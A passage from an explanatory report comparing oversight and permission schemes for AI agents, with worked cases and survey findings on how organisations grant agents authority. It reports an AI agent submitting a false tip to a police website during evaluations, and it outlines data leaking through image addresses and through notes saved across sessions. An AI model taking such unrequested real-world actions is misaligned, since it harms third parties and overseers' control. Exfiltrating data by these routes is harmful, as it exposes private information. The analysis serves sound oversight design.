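| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Unsuitable, because the data is sensitive | Unsuitable, if someone recognises the risk | Depends on the notes |
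| AWS | Acts alone | Needs approval for forms it can't withdraw | Notifies an operator |
| Meta | No supervision required | No supervision required | Needs approval or another reliable check |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | 6.2 (Tier 3) | 26.4 (Tier 2) | 19.6 (Tier 2) |

### Public data, high stakes

An agent like the web researcher has already caused trouble. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune covered the case in October in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". It was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed that month in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, and Anthropic called their overall impact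 minimal. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or led them to suspect an innocent person.

If the agent had read only public pages, a scheme based on secrecy would have had nothing to protect. The Rule of Two would have allowed the agent to work unsupervised, since it had properties A and C but not B. One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that fills out forms on arbitrary websites. Meta would run its browser in a sandbox without saved logins and limit its access to private information, which protects the user but not the police. Meta says that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes, so this isn't a failure of the rule, but a company that relied on it alone would have had no protection in this case.

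Stanford's tiers can be applied to the agent in two conflicting ways. The agent could take an action that was hard to reverse, which puts it in the high tier. But Stanford says its examples for each tier are in scope only if they touch administrative, high-risk or health data. If that limit applies to the tiers as well, an agent with only public data falls outside them. The separate advice to approve external communications would have helped if someone had counted a web form as a communication.

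AWS's approach would require approval if the developer had graded the submission as high-risk. But the same form-filling tool can search a library catalogue or report a murder suspect, so the grade has to depend on the website and the likely effect. The score from Narayanan and Nagaraj depends on whose harm the assessor counts. If the assessor counts only the company's losses and sets I at 2, the web researcher scores 8.4 and falls in the lowest tier. If harm to a wrongly accused stranger raises I to 9, it scores 29.4 and falls in the highest tier.

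Grading the intended task would probably have missed the danger, because nobody intended the agent to contact the police. OpenAI's maximum completed effect is more useful here, because an agent that can submit any online form, whatever the agent's task, can send a false report to any authority that accepts reports online. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which removed the permission instead of adding an approver.

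### Secret data with no way out

The file reader presents the opposite problem. Stanford would put it in the high tier, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would advise against using it. Meta would require no supervision. Narayanan and Nagaraj's score for it is low, partly because they give the smallest weight to any tool that reads internal data, even personnel files.

The lenient schemes are closer to right if the agent has no way to send data out. Only Ana sees its answers, and she is already allowed to read the files, so approving each step would prevent very little. The agent's answers still need to be accurate and its access list correct. If managers began using its summaries to decide whom to promote, its stakes would no longer be 1, which is why it makes sense that Stanford lists human resources work among its high-tier examples.

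But "no way out" is hard to achieve. A chat window that loads images from the web can leak data through the image addresses, as happened in the attack on ChatGPT's Mac app. The model's provider may also keep a copy of the text. IMDA notes that risk rises when an agent with sensitive data can also store it across sessions. The Rule of Two can miss this risk because it applies to one session at a time. If the file reader saved a note about a salary and the web researcher loaded it the next day, private data would reach an agent that reads untrusted pages and can submit forms. The rule would catch this only if the company counted the note as private data in the second session.

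### Do organisations follow such schemes?

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said their organisations let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Illumio published the survey (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*) and presumably paid for it. The company sells microsegmentation, which divides a network into zones to limit what each program can reach, so it benefits if companies worry about agents with too much access.

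The 70% figure could mean that organisations are careless, or that they now reserve approval for high-stakes actions, as AWS recommends. Other answers suggest carelessness. According to Zorz, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

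Respondents also seem to value limits on access more in principle than in practice. Lagonsin reports that 69% thought limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat, but only 25% named explicitly defined permitted actions as one of their two main controls. And 26% were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision, which Stanford would have a person approve.

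A smaller survey found a similar gap. Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, a security company. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it.

A Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by Token Security, found that organisations govern agents based on the risk of an action and on human authorisation more than on fixed permissions. AWS and Dayos take roughly the same approach, but it requires someone to decide which actions are risky. In a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, 45% of respondents cited difficulty in defining when an agent may act without a person's approval.
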